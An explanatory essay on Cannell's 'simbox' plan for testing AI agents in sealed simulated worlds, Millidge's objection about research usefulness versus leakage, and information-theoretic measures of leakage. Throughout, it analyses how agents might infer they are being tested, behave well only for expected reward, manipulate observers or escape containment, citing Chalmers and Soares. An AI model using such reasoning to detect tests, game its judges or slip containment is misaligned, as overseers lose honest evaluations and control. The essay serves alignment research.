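# Simulated test worlds for AI: the conflict between useful machine-learning research and hiding the real world

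## The simbox proposal and the objection to it

A simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", is a virtual world in which developers train and test AI agents that know nothing of the real world. The agents spend their whole existence there, while the developers watch from outside to learn how they behave as they grow more capable. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems whose goals agree with people's. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written for the forum LessWrong since at least 2010, described it at length in September 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Within two days, Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the plan's requirements conflict. For agents in a simulation to make machine learning (ML) discoveries that work in the real world, their world has to resemble ours, but that resemblance would let them learn about the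 real world, which the simulation is meant to prevent.

An agent is an AI system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. What it can do depends on its architecture, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it. The architecture includes the structure of the neural network, the rule by which the network changes as it learns, and the objective of that learning. The training data are mostly text for a language model, while an agent in a game learns from the sights, events and conversations it encounters there.

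Developers can train one architecture in two different environments and get two systems with equal capacity to learn but very different knowledge. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell illustrates this with von Neumann and Einstein. Had either been raised in a village around 400 BCE, he thinks, they would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. His plan depends on this gap between what a mind is capable of learning and what its environment lets it know. An architecture that would be dangerous after training on the internet might be harmless after growing up in a simulated village with no electricity, and developers could still learn a good deal about its character.

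In recursive self-improvement, an AI repeatedly improves AI systems, including its own successors. Each improved system is better at the next round of research, so the process might reinforce itself. Writers on LessWrong call a very fast version "FOOM" and disagree about whether it can happen.

### Cannell's proposal

Cannell argues for testing AI in simulation by comparing it with other dangerous technologies. Governments no longer test nuclear weapons by setting them off, and car makers run their designs through simulations even though a car can do far less harm. He expects powerful AI to be more dangerous than either, and he considers it deeply unwise to test it first in "our one and only precious mainline reality". He most wants to learn what an agent does once it has enough power that nobody can stop it. If that experiment went badly outside a simulation, people would have no chance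 to run it again.

The worlds he has in mind vary greatly in richness. The simplest useful simbox, according to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, could be a text adventure in which a language model narrates and the agents type commands and talk to one another. A mid-range one would look like the block-building game Minecraft. The most elaborate would approach the realism of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*, usually with a fantasy setting in which magic replaces technology. He thinks exact physics matters little, because an intelligent agent learns the regularities of whatever world it is in.

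The design includes magic partly because Cannell wants to measure intelligence as well as kindness, and in particular how good an architecture would be at inventing technology in our world. A system of magic can serve as a hard intellectual puzzle that agents have a strong reason to solve, because solving it helps them survive. It also lets the designers compress a long technological history into a short run, with spells standing in for nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or the copying of minds into computers.

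Panels of human judges watch the agents and score them for alignment, which Cannell defines as the degree to which one agent steers the world where the others would steer it if they could. The judges can also read an agent's mental states and thought history. The developers train narrow AI helpers to predict the judges' ratings, so that they can evaluate more behavior than people could alone. The agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. Cannell also proposes rules about what information may enter or leave the simulation, and he wants to avoid sim awareness, an agent's belief that its world is a simulation or a test, because an agent with that belief might behave well just to get a good result.

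The most promising agents take a final test, in which one of them acquires overwhelming magical power. It can either revive all the other agents and permanently empower them, but die doing so, or keep power over the world forever at their expense. Cannell sees this as a stand-in for the choice a real AI might one day face about us. He also suggests that the operators could copy the other agents, including dead ones, out of several finished worlds and let them choose the winner under whom they would rather live again.

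The operators use simboxes to select designs. An individual agent generally lives and dies in its simbox, but the operators learn whether agents of a certain architecture, raised in many different worlds, tend to turn out altruistic. Cannell's candidate is LOVE, the abbreviation in his post's title, which stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment means the ability to steer the future. His agents begin by seeking power for themselves, because that drive makes them learn, and as they mature they come to serve the values or empowerment of others. If the change comes too early, the agent may never learn enough to understand anyone else, and if it comes too late, the agent may become a strong and selfish adult. Nobody can work out the right timing on paper, which is a good part of why he wants so many trial runs. He calls it graduation when an agent or architecture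 passes and is released into the real world.

### The 2010 forerunner

Cannell had published an earlier version of the proposal, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), which he now describes as "prescient but flawed". In it he imagined a community of AIs who rationally believe, given all the evidence available to them, that they are human. They would not try to escape, because they would not know there was anything to escape from. One commenter called the scheme a naive security measure that would fail against anything smarter than its keepers, and asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could keep up such a ruse against a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that an AI that knows about its jailers poses a different problem from one that doesn't and may lack the evidence to infer that it is in a box.

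In the 2010 scheme, unlike the later one, Cannell wanted the AIs to do useful work, a difference that bears directly on Millidge's objection. He hoped they would help develop faster computers and uploading, the transfer of human minds to machines. He also wanted to keep them from thinking about AI too soon, so he proposed altering the facts of their world to make brains look more powerful than they are, computers weaker, and AI harder to build. He acknowledged in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* that too much "fudging" would make the AIs less useful for developing those technologies. He suggested splitting the work, with brain research in worlds where computers lag far behind and computer research in worlds where brains are far more powerful than ours.

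The drawback of falsifying a research world was described as a practical nuisance in 2010, and Millidge later used it as an argument against the plan.

### The exchange of September 2022

On 29 and 30 September, Millidge and Cannell argued in the comments under the 2022 post, though they agreed on much. Millidge thought that if AI advances gradually, success will almost certainly involve many rounds of simulated alignment tests, and he wanted people to build simboxes. His doubts were about the expense and about cases where an AI improves itself quickly.

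Millidge objected that simboxes would be expensive, since he supposed that a useful one would need hundreds or thousands of agents living through long periods at not much faster than real time. Cannell answered that many copies of an agent can learn in parallel, and that an architecture costs the same to train inside a simbox as outside. If finding a good design takes N training runs, a developer who uses simboxes does those N runs in the simbox and one more outside it, for N + 1 in all. He estimated that the extra run would take about 10²⁵ operations, based on a brain-sized model performing 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years of experience. He put its cost at under $10 million on 2022 hardware.

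Self-improvement was harder to test. Millidge regarded it as the fundamental source of the danger from AI, and he could not see how a simbox would test for it. A fantasy world can easily let an agent gain power, for example by learning a stronger spell, but Millidge asked what the operators would do if an agent brewed a potion that made it twice as intelligent.

The difficulty is that an agent's intelligence comes from a real neural network running on real chips. Programmers can write any rule they like about what a fireball burns in the simulation, but they can't make a potion increase an agent's intelligence just by writing a rule. Someone outside the simulation has to improve the network, and Millidge considered two ways of doing so.

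The operators could give the agent more computing power. Researchers have measured how performance rises with computing power and data, and Millidge read these relationships, known as scaling laws, as showing strongly diminishing returns. If, for example, ability grew as the cube root of computing power, an agent would need eight times as much to become twice as able. He expected the first human-level AIs to be using nearly all the computing power their makers could get already. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell estimated that such a system would need a small supercomputer of 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, so an eightfold upgrade in the middle of a run would require 700 to 7,000 more.

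Or the operators could give the agent a better algorithm. Recursive self-improvement would presumably consist largely of finding better algorithms, and Millidge thought simulating this was almost necessarily impossible, because "if we knew better algorithms we would have included them" from the start. But operators could deliberately start an agent on their second-best algorithm and give it the best one along with the potion, and they would learn something about whether its good behaviour continues after the change. They could not give it an algorithm better than the best one people already have, though, and the fear of runaway self-improvement is about what happens beyond that point.

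Cannell had to take the question seriously because he holds that "strong intelligence demands recursive self-improvement". He uses the phrase loosely, for any drive to increase one's own abilities and influence, which a wizard's apprentice can have without redesigning a neural network. He told Millidge that he doubted much room for improvement exists. In his view, brains already come close to the best possible learning algorithms, so an AI that matches them will have used up most of the "algorithmic slack", the gap between the methods in use and the best possible methods. If the slack turns out to be large, he added, developers can build each new advance into the next generation of simboxes, or "upgrade agents mid-sim using magic potions or what not". Agents that had graduated could also join the engineers outside and help design better AI and better simboxes.

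Two months later, a reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog raised a related worry in *Blog post review* (2022) that something about the simbox might hold back runaway self-improvement, which would then begin once the AI was released. The reviewer's intuition put the chance of this at less than 1%. The review gives no argument for that number, but says the possibility would deserve more thought if anyone carried out the plan. Millidge's potion is a reason to think the estimate is too low, because it describes how a simbox would hold back any improvement that the operators cannot supply themselves.

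Millidge stated the objection while explaining why he did not see how upgrades were supposed to work. Earlier in the same comment, he had complained about training data. Developers of language models can easily get data because people have already written it. They could not give that text to agents in a simbox, since it is full of information about people, how ML works and the possibility of living in a simulation. The agents would need a substitute history, and he thought producing one would take resources closer to those needed to simulate a civilisation than to train a single mind. Cannell disagreed that it would take so much, arguing that an agent's own experience in a game-like world is all the data it needs.

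ML research inside the simulation raises the same information problem, and here more money cannot solve it. If the agents do real research and find a better algorithm, the operators can use it only if the agents worked in "a reality which is close enough to our own that its insights transfer". The agents would then learn about our world from theirs, which, Millidge wrote, "defeats the whole point of having a sim". If the designers instead replace AI research with a magical counterpart, such as potion-making, an agent's breakthrough is only fictional. It contains no algorithm that the operators could install in the agent to make it cleverer, let alone use in their own systems, and the operators "won't necessarily be able to invent the new ML techniques" needed to match the story.

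Cannell answered that no agent in his simboxes does ML research. If that holds, his 2022 plan avoids the first half of the dilemma, but his 2010 plan, with its communities of researchers, faces it. Anyone who hoped to use a simbox to safely get valuable work from a capable but untested AI, without the AI learning whom it is working for, would face it too.

*Blog post review* also describes a trade-off between making an alignment test realistic and keeping the AI from breaking out. This trade-off is milder than Millidge's because a test of character needs only other agents, temptations and real stakes, all of which a simulated kingdom of wizards can supply. For research, the simulation must match our world in whatever the discovery depends on, which might be the behaviour of computer chips, the statistics of human language, or only mathematics.

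How far the objection applies therefore depends on whether a simulated world can be enough like ours for its ML discoveries to work here, and still keep sensitive facts from the agents who make them. Sensitive facts are those that would be harmful for an agent to know: how human psychology works, how to break into a computer, or that the world is a test. Fidelity is how closely the simulated world matches the real one in a stated respect, such as physics, computing hardware or culture. Transfer is the degree to which something that agents find in the simulation holds in the real world. Leakage is the information about the real world that agents can obtain, either because someone reveals it or because they infer it, and some of it is harmless. Millidge's argument rests on the assumption that the fidelity needed for transfer also leaks sensitive facts.

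## The argument, premise by premise

Millidge neither numbered his premises nor used any mathematics, so the version here is a reconstruction. It has four premises:

1. An ML insight found in a simulation works in our world only if the simulation shares certain features with our world.
2. An agent able to find the insight can learn those features.
3. Those features reveal sensitive facts.
4. Revealing sensitive facts defeats the purpose of isolating the agent.

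If all four premises hold, a simbox whose agents make ML discoveries that people can use has already failed. But the premises must hold for every insight, agent, feature and sensitive fact. The conclusion would not follow if even one class of useful insights needed nothing from our world, or if one set of features helped researchers without revealing anything harmful.

Each premise is partly a matter of degree. An algorithm that halves the cost of training in the simulation might save only a tenth of it here. An agent can faintly suspect something about our world or be nearly certain of it, and features can reveal anything from almost nothing to a great deal about people. Premise 4 seems closest to a yes-or-no matter, because a single fact, such as that the world is a test, could ruin an experiment. But even Cannell does not aim to block all transfer of information. He told Millidge that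 doing so "wouldn't even permit a sim", and that he wants to keep out modern knowledge and anything out of character for the simulated world.

If the premises hold only to a degree, Millidge's contradiction becomes a trade-off, in which operators who want more useful research have to accept more leakage. The premises don't specify how much leakage a given amount of useful research requires. Millidge is right in practice if even slightly useful research requires a ruinous leak, but wrong if a lot of useful research requires only a harmless one.

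The premises also have to concern the same features. Suppose a discovery depends on how fast our chips fetch data from memory, while the dangerous facts are about human psychology. The agent could learn everything about the chips and the argument would still fail at premise 3, unless the agent could infer something from the chips about the people who made them.

### World-specific and world-independent insights

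An ML insight is world-specific if it works only given particular facts about our hardware, data or methods, and world-independent if it rests on mathematics and so would work in almost any world. Premise 1 is true of world-specific insights by definition but false of world-independent ones, so its force depends on how much valuable ML research is of each kind.

A trick for multiplying complex numbers, usually credited to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, is a simple example of a world-independent discovery. The ordinary method takes four multiplications, and the trick takes three, plus a few extra additions. An apprentice in a simulated kingdom of wizards could work it out with a stick and some sand, and it would be just as correct in the real world. Whether the trick is worth using is world-specific, because it saves time only where multiplying takes longer than adding, which depends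 on the hardware.

The transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, is a world-specific case. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell attributes its success largely to how our chips are built. A graphics processor of 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so a network that uses each number once and then fetches another leaves the chip idle almost all the time. The transformer avoids this by processing about a thousand steps of a sequence in parallel, reusing what it has fetched. Cannell calls this a "strange design choice" that makes sense on such hardware. In a brain, memory and computation are in the same place, and researchers whose computers worked that way would have much less reason to invent the transformer.

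### The data-processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can make premises 1 and 2 more precise. Let W be our world, E everything the agent observes in the simulation, and A the insight it finds. There is only one real world, but the agent doesn't know what it is like, so W ranges over all the worlds that might exist outside the simulation, each with the probability a well-informed observer would give it before seeing E.

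Mutual information, written I(W;A), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about W, on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It equals the average base-2 logarithm of the ratio p(w,a) / (p(w)p(a)) over all combinations of a world w and an insight a, weighted by p(w,a). Here p(w,a) is the probability that w and a occur together, and p(w) and p(a) are their separate probabilities. If W and A are independent, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

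For now, assume that the agent has no access to our world except through what it observes. W affects E, E affects A, and nothing else connects W with A. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it W → E → A. The data-processing inequality holds for every such chain:

I(W;A) ≤ I(W;E)

The proof starts from two ways of dividing the information that E and A together carry about W: I(W;E) + I(W;A|E) = I(W;A) + I(W;E|A), where the bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows E learns nothing more about W from A, so I(W;A|E) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(W;A) can't exceed I(W;E).

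So the agent, however clever, can fit its insight to our world only as closely as the leaked information allows. If E carries 3 bits about W, the agent can at best distinguish eight equally likely kinds of world and pick a method that suits the right one. With complete isolation, I(W;E) is zero, and a world-specific insight would suit our hardware only by luck. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* (2019) applies the inequality to databases in the same way. If what an analyst receives is statistically independent of the data, it is also independent of whatever the analyst hoped to learn from the data, so it can't help the analyst learn it.

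An AI can find a world-independent insight without any information about our world leaking into its simulation. Gauss's trick, for example, is the same in every possible world, so I(W;A) is zero for it, yet it is still useful. The inequality limits only how closely an insight can fit our world, and that fit is just one source of the insight's value. The inequality doesn't support premise 3 either, because W covers everything about our world, from memory speeds to what frightens people, and I(W;E) measures the total information about all of it.

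In practice, I(W;E) will not be zero even for a simulated kingdom of wizards, because the people who make it will leave some trace of themselves in it. Cannell expects human writers to design the worlds with help from language models, and a simulation engine to fill in the cities and landscapes from their text. He also allows for "divine intervention", in which people enter the simulation as characters to guide the first agents.

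The agent's architecture is a second input, because people in our world designed it and, by Cannell's own account, shaped it to suit our chips. If D stands for that design, the chain runs from W to the pair (E,D) and then to A. The correct limit is therefore I(W;A) ≤ I(W;E,D), which can be larger than I(W;E). An agent that studied how its own mind works could find a learning rule that suits our hardware without seeing a computer in its world.

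The second input makes research easier and containment harder. Designers can remove every trace of our chips from the agent's surroundings and still leave one in its own network. The agent can learn from that trace only if it can examine the network. People thought with neurons for most of history without knowing what neurons were, and an agent that can't examine its own workings might remain equally ignorant. But an agent that does research on minds like its own needs some ability to examine those workings.

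### The privacy funnel

Premise 3 is about the leakage of sensitive facts, which needs a separate measure. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) studies a very similar problem in data privacy. A person wants to share data with an analyst in return for a service, but the data are correlated with something private, so the person releases a distorted version. The problem is to find the distortion that reveals the least about the private matter while keeping a required amount of useful information.

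In a simbox, S can stand for the sensitive facts, X for the features of our world that a discovery depends on, and E again for what the agent observes. The designers choose the probability of showing each E for each true value of X. For a required amount of useful information R, the privacy funnel is the problem:

minimise I(S;E), subject to I(X;E) ≥ R

Makhdoumi and colleagues assume another Markov chain, S → X → E, in which the release E depends on the private fact S only through the useful data X. In these terms, premise 3 is the claim that for every R large enough to be worth having, even the smallest achievable I(S;E) is harmful.

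Makhdoumi and colleagues tried the method on the 1994 United States census. They treated a person's age and income level as private, and tried to release as much as possible about age, gender and education. Their algorithm starts by releasing everything exactly, then merges values two at a time. At each step it makes the merge that cuts the leak most, as long as enough useful information remains, though this may not give the best result overall. They also ran the algorithm in reverse to find distortions that leak a lot for the same usefulness, and plotted the gap between the two results to show the range of leakage a careless design could produce.

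A simulation's usefulness for research does not alone determine how much it reveals about the real world. Two simulations can be equally useful while one lets the agent learn far more about us, because its designers copied details that the research didn't need. A designer could imitate the merging step by blurring such details. For example, agents might learn that memory is much slower than arithmetic without learning how many bytes a second any real chip can fetch.

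Whether a compromise is worth seeking also depends on how the minimum leak grows with usefulness. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) showed that the smallest achievable leak is a convex function of the required usefulness, so its graph, which starts at zero, either rises in a straight line or bends upward. Designers who accept half as much useful information can therefore always cut the minimum leak by at least half, and sometimes by much more.

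Computing the curve for a real simbox would be harder. Privacy researchers usually know how their data and secrets are correlated, or can estimate it from many examples. For instance, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) applies the funnel to face recognition, where developers have photographs of many people. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that mutual information is hard to estimate even with plenty of samples. Simbox designers have only one real world to sample, so they would have to guess which facts a capable agent could connect, and the agent might see connections they had missed.

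### A worked example

Suppose the best learning rule depends on a single hardware bit X. If X is 1, our chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data, and one rule works best. If X is 0, the two speeds are similar, and a different rule works best. A sensitive bit H records whether our computers have a security flaw. The flaw is common on one kind of chip and rare on the other, so H agrees with X 90% of the time. Before seeing anything, the agent should consider both values of each bit equally likely.

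The designers build a simulated world and give its computer chips the real value of X, except that with probability q, the error rate, they use the opposite value. The agent finds the best rule for the chips it sees, and the operators try that rule in the real world.

| Error rate q | Rule suits our hardware | Leak about H | Agent can guess H correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
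| 0.2 | 80% | 0.17 bits | 74% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

In the middle row, the agent's evidence matches H if the display is right and X agrees with H, or if the display is wrong and X disagrees with H. The probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and they disagree with probability d, one carries 1 + d log₂ d + (1 − d) log₂(1 − d) bits of information about the other. Here d = 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, which gives 0.17 bits.

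With a 20% error rate instead of perfect fidelity, the operators lose a fifth of their successes and remove about two thirds of the leak. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what an agent could do with a guess about the flaw that has a 74% chance of being right. The designers also have to choose the error once and keep it fixed. If the simulated chips behaved wrongly at random in 20% of separate tests, an agent could run five tests, go with the majority, and be right about X 94% of the time.

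If the display depends only on X, every setting in this example that gives useful information also leaks some information about H. Asoodeh and Calmon explain that a display can be useful without leaking only if different values of X shift the agent's guess about H in ways that can cancel out. Here X has only two values, so the shifts can't cancel, and any hint about X is also a hint about H.

When the useful fact has more than two values, a display can often reveal something about it without leaking the secret. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) works through a case in which the secret has two values and the useful fact has four, which can be read as four types of chip. Before seeing a display, an observer gives the secret's first value a probability of 46.25%. Learning that the chip is type 1 would lower that to 30%, and learning that it is type 2 would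 raise it to 80%. A display that means "type 1 or type 2", in the right proportions, leaves it at exactly 46.25%. With three such displays, a designer can release 0.91 of the 1.75 bits of useful information without leaking anything about the secret.

Rassouli and Gündüz note that some release of this kind is always possible when the useful fact has more values than the secret, so Premise 3 is not mathematically necessary. But this result offers simboxes limited help, because the sensitive facts about our world, taken together, probably have far more possible values than the features that any one discovery depends on. In that case, zero leakage is possible only if the sensitive facts and the useful features happen to be correlated in the right way. The cancellation also depends on knowing the probabilities exactly, so some information would leak to an agent with better estimates than its designers.

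Simbox designers do have an advantage over the designer in the basic funnel, because they know H as well as X. Rassouli and Gündüz found that when the useful quantity and the secret are correlated Gaussians, a useful release with zero leakage is impossible if it depends only on the useful quantity, but possible if it can also depend on the secret.

The same method works on the two bits. The designers show the agent X whenever X differs from H. When the two are equal, they show X in one case out of nine and otherwise build a world with no computers. The agent therefore learns the true value of X in 20% of cases, and H is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent sees. If it guesses in the remaining cases, its rule suits our hardware 60% of the time.

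The operators can do even better by running two simulations, one with each kind of chip, and using the rule from the one that matches our hardware. Neither simulation depends on what our chips are like, so neither agent learns anything about them, yet the operators always get the right rule. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since people who know W directly make the final choice. The method is an exception to premise 2, because each agent learns the features its discovery depends on but has no evidence that our chips have them.

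The number of simulations needed doubles with each yes-or-no fact about our world that a discovery depends on, so ten facts would require 1,024 simulations. Most discoveries probably depend on features that can't be reduced to ten yes-or-no facts. One of the simulated agents would also hold true beliefs about our hardware just by assuming its own world was real, which would matter if it ever escaped.

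### Why counting bits misleads

In the example, H is the only secret, so more bits about H do mean more exposure on average. But the sensitive facts about a whole world differ greatly in importance, so a leak of more bits can do less harm. Suppose the agent in one simulation learns the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions about the shapes of our coastlines, while the agent in another learns only that its world is a test. The first simulation leaks 5,000 times as many bits, but the second leak is the one that could, in Cannell's words, "spoil our testing process".

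By this measure, revealing that secret can count as almost no leak. Suppose an agent initially believes there is a 1% chance that its world is a test. Its uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so telling it the answer leaks at most 0.08 bits by the standard average. That is less than half the leak about the security flaw at an error rate of 20%. The average is low because the agent thinks its world is probably not a test, in which case the truth would tell it little, but a simbox is always a test.

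*When Not All Bits Are Equal* (2014) explains that the common measures of leakage are best suited to secrets that are all equally valuable. Computer security researchers have looked for measures that take worth into account. One is g-leakage, which *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines with a gain function. This function rates how much each possible guess is worth to the attacker, from 0 to 1, given the true value of the secret. The leak is the improvement in the attacker's best expected gain. If a correct guess about coastlines is worth 0 and a correct guess about the test is worth 1, the first simulation leaks nothing and the second leaks a lot.

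Whoever chooses those numbers for a simbox would be guessing what a very capable agent could do with a given fact. Coastlines are probably safe to reveal. Attackers have used the exact timing of a chip's memory, which seems just as harmless, to steal passwords and encryption keys.

Even for a single secret, two designs can be equally useful but leak different numbers of bits. In the worked example, the designers could show the true value of X 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, instead of showing a value with a 20% error rate. An agent that guesses when it sees nothing would still pick the right rule 80% of the time. The leak about H would rise from 0.17 to 0.32 bits, but the agent's chance of guessing H correctly would stay at 74%.

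*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) recommends maximal leakage, a measure based on the advantage in guessing, which is 0.57 bits for both displays. By that measure they are equally bad, but they could lead to quite different behaviour. Under the display with the 20% error rate, the agent is never more than 74% sure of H, while under the other it is 90% sure more than half the time. An agent that would attempt a break-in only when it was at least 85% confident would never try under the first display but usually would under the second. If it would try at 70%, the first display would be worse.

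Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a partial defence of measuring leaks in bits. They proved that if an adversary's loss from a wrong belief about the secret is at most L, then seeing the release can improve the adversary's average result by no more than 2√2 × L × √I. Here I is the mutual information between the secret and the release, measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). If the stakes are bounded, a small enough leak can therefore do little harm, however the adversary uses it. But because of the square root, the leak must be very small. A leak of a hundredth of a bit still permits a gain of up to 24% of L, and lowering that limit to 1% would require a leak below about 0.00002 bits. The real gain may be far lower than the limit, but few people would want to rely on that where L includes an escape.

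Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy* proposes using this effect to release information about a hidden feature of a database without revealing anything about any single entry. In a simbox, the same effect works against the designers. Suppose two ordinary features of our world are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensitive bit is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither feature alone carries any information about the sensitive bit, but together they determine it, so designers who checked the features one at a time would approve both.

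## What the isolation protects

Isolation has two purposes, though Premise 4 treats it as having only one, and a leak can defeat one without affecting the other. The first is containment, since an agent that knows nothing about people or computers can do little harm outside its world. The second is an honest test, since an agent that doesn't know anyone is judging it has no reason to pretend.

If the designers give the simulated villagers real human psychology, an agent might discover that people who have granted a small favour are more likely to grant a large one. This weakens containment, because the trick would also work on an operator if the agent could ever message one. But the discovery gives the agent no reason to think it is being watched, so its behaviour in the village is still good evidence of its character.

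Suppose an agent comes to believe that an unseen judge watches every life and rewards kindness after death. It has learned nothing it could use against people or computers, but it now has a selfish reason to be kind. The operators can no longer tell whether it is kind because it cares about others or because it expects a reward.

A simulated priest could have made up the belief in a judge. The belief would do the same damage even if it were false and had zero mutual information with our world. Containment depends on what the agent knows about us, but an honest test depends on what it believes about its own situation, so the designers can't determine whether the test is safe by measuring leakage.

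Cannell worries more about a spoiled test than about an escape. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he grants that a moderately superhuman agent might be hard to contain if it had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. But he dismisses the idea that his own agents might wake up and hack their way out as "just bad sci-fi".

### Cannell's information rules

Cannell's agents generally begin and end their lives inside the simulation, so that they don't learn what we know and can't take anything out of it. But he also wants to store any agents of moral worth on disk and revive them one day, when that is safe, so the end may not be permanent for all of them.

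The hardware could also create clues. Cannell expects computer memory to be so scarce that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once only if they shared most of their skills and memories. A hundred copies of one mind in the same village would look odd, so he would spread them over a hundred parallel worlds. Each copy would then learn almost 100 times faster than its own experience could explain, and might dream about things that had happened to the others. An agent might well wonder what sort of world it lived in, though it would learn nothing about people or computers from these clues.

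Another rule keeps the agents' knowledge at a "primitive pre-tech" level. Cannell told Millidge that the aim is to filter out modern or out-of-character knowledge, not all information. Keeping out modern knowledge mostly serves containment, since an agent that can program a computer would be more dangerous if it escaped. The filter on out-of-character knowledge is mostly there to protect the test. For example, a signpost in English, in a land where nobody speaks it, wouldn't help an agent escape but would make agents wonder who wrote it. Cannell thinks makers of open-world role-playing games already manage most of this without "even trying very hard", apart from the jokes they hide for players.

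The filter lets agents learn most things that are true of our world, such as how tides work, what grief is like, and how to run a farm. By this standard, premise 4 is false of most leaks. But facts about computer chips and the training of neural networks are both modern and out of place in a medieval kingdom, so the filter removes much of what an ML researcher would need.

Cannell would also limit what leaves the simulation. If an agent offers little benefit for its risk, he would let out "only a few to zero bits", such as its scores. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, while a 2,000-character program takes 16,000 bits before compression. An agent under this rule therefore couldn't send out a new learning algorithm, even if it found one without learning anything about us. He reserves full transfer for agents whose strategic value is high compared with their risk.

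The human judges see far more than seven bits. Cannell sees little risk in streaming simboxes to the public, though he is warier of letting people join as characters, because players have their own motives. Watching is fairly safe as long as the agent doesn't know it has an audience, because it then has no reason to send one a message. An agent that believed in a watching god might pray, and the operators would hear the prayer, but the agent would have little idea what would influence them.

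The last rule concerns religion, and Cannell considers it harder to keep than the others. If agents expect a reward in an afterlife for good behaviour, the judges can't be sure that their good behaviour reflects altruism. The operators could read the agents' minds, but doing so for every important decision might take too many resources. He would rather design worlds whose religions don't promise judgement, or whose gods judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism. Aztec religion came close to this. In Cannell's account, the Aztecs believed that one paradise was reserved for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases, and that most souls went to an underworld however they had lived.

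He admits that history is not encouraging. Belief in an afterlife with some form of judgement arose repeatedly among peoples who had little contact with one another, and the religions that promise it most clearly have spread the furthest. "If our world is a simbox," he writes, "it seems perhaps poorly designed". His counterexamples are the Greek philosophers and Confucianism, which puts little emphasis on an afterlife. In a comment he added that early simboxes would not run for many generations, leaving less time for a new religion to spread. Even so, designers can keep out every fact about our world more easily than they can stop intelligent agents from wondering whether they are being judged.

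### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the same kind of isolation more than a decade before Cannell's post. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on his talk that year, lists his conditions: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out, named after the pill in *The Matrix*) and no outside input, and go slowly. The people outside would have to watch without letting the AI detect their reactions, or it might learn to manipulate them.

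That condition is hard to meet in a simbox, because the operators intervene. Cannell would have them guide the first agents, shut down unhelpful worlds and repair anomalies, and an agent that could see any of this would be seeing the operators react. He suggests they could rewind time after the worst glitches, which would at least erase the agents' memory of them.

In 2010, Chalmers published a fuller and less hopeful argument. He wrote that a perfectly sealed simulation is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI has to affect us somehow to be useful or even interesting. At the very least we have to observe it, and observing it lets information leak out.

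Outward leaks matter because the AI could use them to influence the people who decide whether to release it. If it knows about us and can communicate, it can promise to cure diseases or end poverty. Even without a direct channel, an AI that had read human texts could work out what its observers would like to see and behave accordingly. Chalmers concluded that designers must also stop information from leaking in. They can't stop all of it, because people design the simulated world and an AI can draw inferences from the design. He imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the simulated world's inhabitants, who would search for mistakes that reveal their creators' weaknesses.

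Chalmers wrote of a superintelligence confined this way that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, which he thought people could probably observe for a while without giving them control over our world. He treated leakproofing as an ideal to approximate, much as Cannell treats his filter.

Chalmers and Millidge both argue that perfect isolation conflicts with usefulness, but for different reasons. For Chalmers, the useful part is what comes out of the simbox. If that is only a verdict on the agent's character, a few bits may be enough, so a simbox that only tests character can accept a small outward leak. Accepting that leak doesn't resolve Millidge's conflict, which is about what has to go into the simbox before the agents can do useful ML research.

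Chalmers also noticed that a common way of building virtual worlds would keep agents ignorant of their own minds. If one program simulates the world and another runs the agents, an agent that dissects a body won't find the "brain" that does its thinking. He expected such agents to become dualists, who believe that mind and body are separate, and they would be right. This separation keeps them from examining their own networks for clues to our technology. It also stops them from improving their minds unless the operators give them special access, and agents with that access would soon learn that somebody had engineered them.

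### Could an agent tell?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a capable AI would recognise the real world when it reached it. He was criticising a different plan from Cannell's. In the plan Soares criticised, developers pass an AI through a series of nested simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world, and it might then behave well out of caution even after release.

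Soares points out that reality is very large and would be the first place the AI had seen that contained a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist. Reality also has far more computing power than the AI, which the AI could check by experiment. Turbulent water takes an enormous amount of calculation to simulate accurately, so a simulation with limited computing power would have to approximate it. The laws of physics also seem simple, whereas a game like Minecraft is full of arbitrary choices and probably needs more code than physics needs equations.

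In one of his examples, an AI makes superhumanly good trades on the stock market, and human traders respond with a billion trades of their own over the next day. Operators could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but they would struggle to fake a whole civilisation's response to a move that no human could have thought of.

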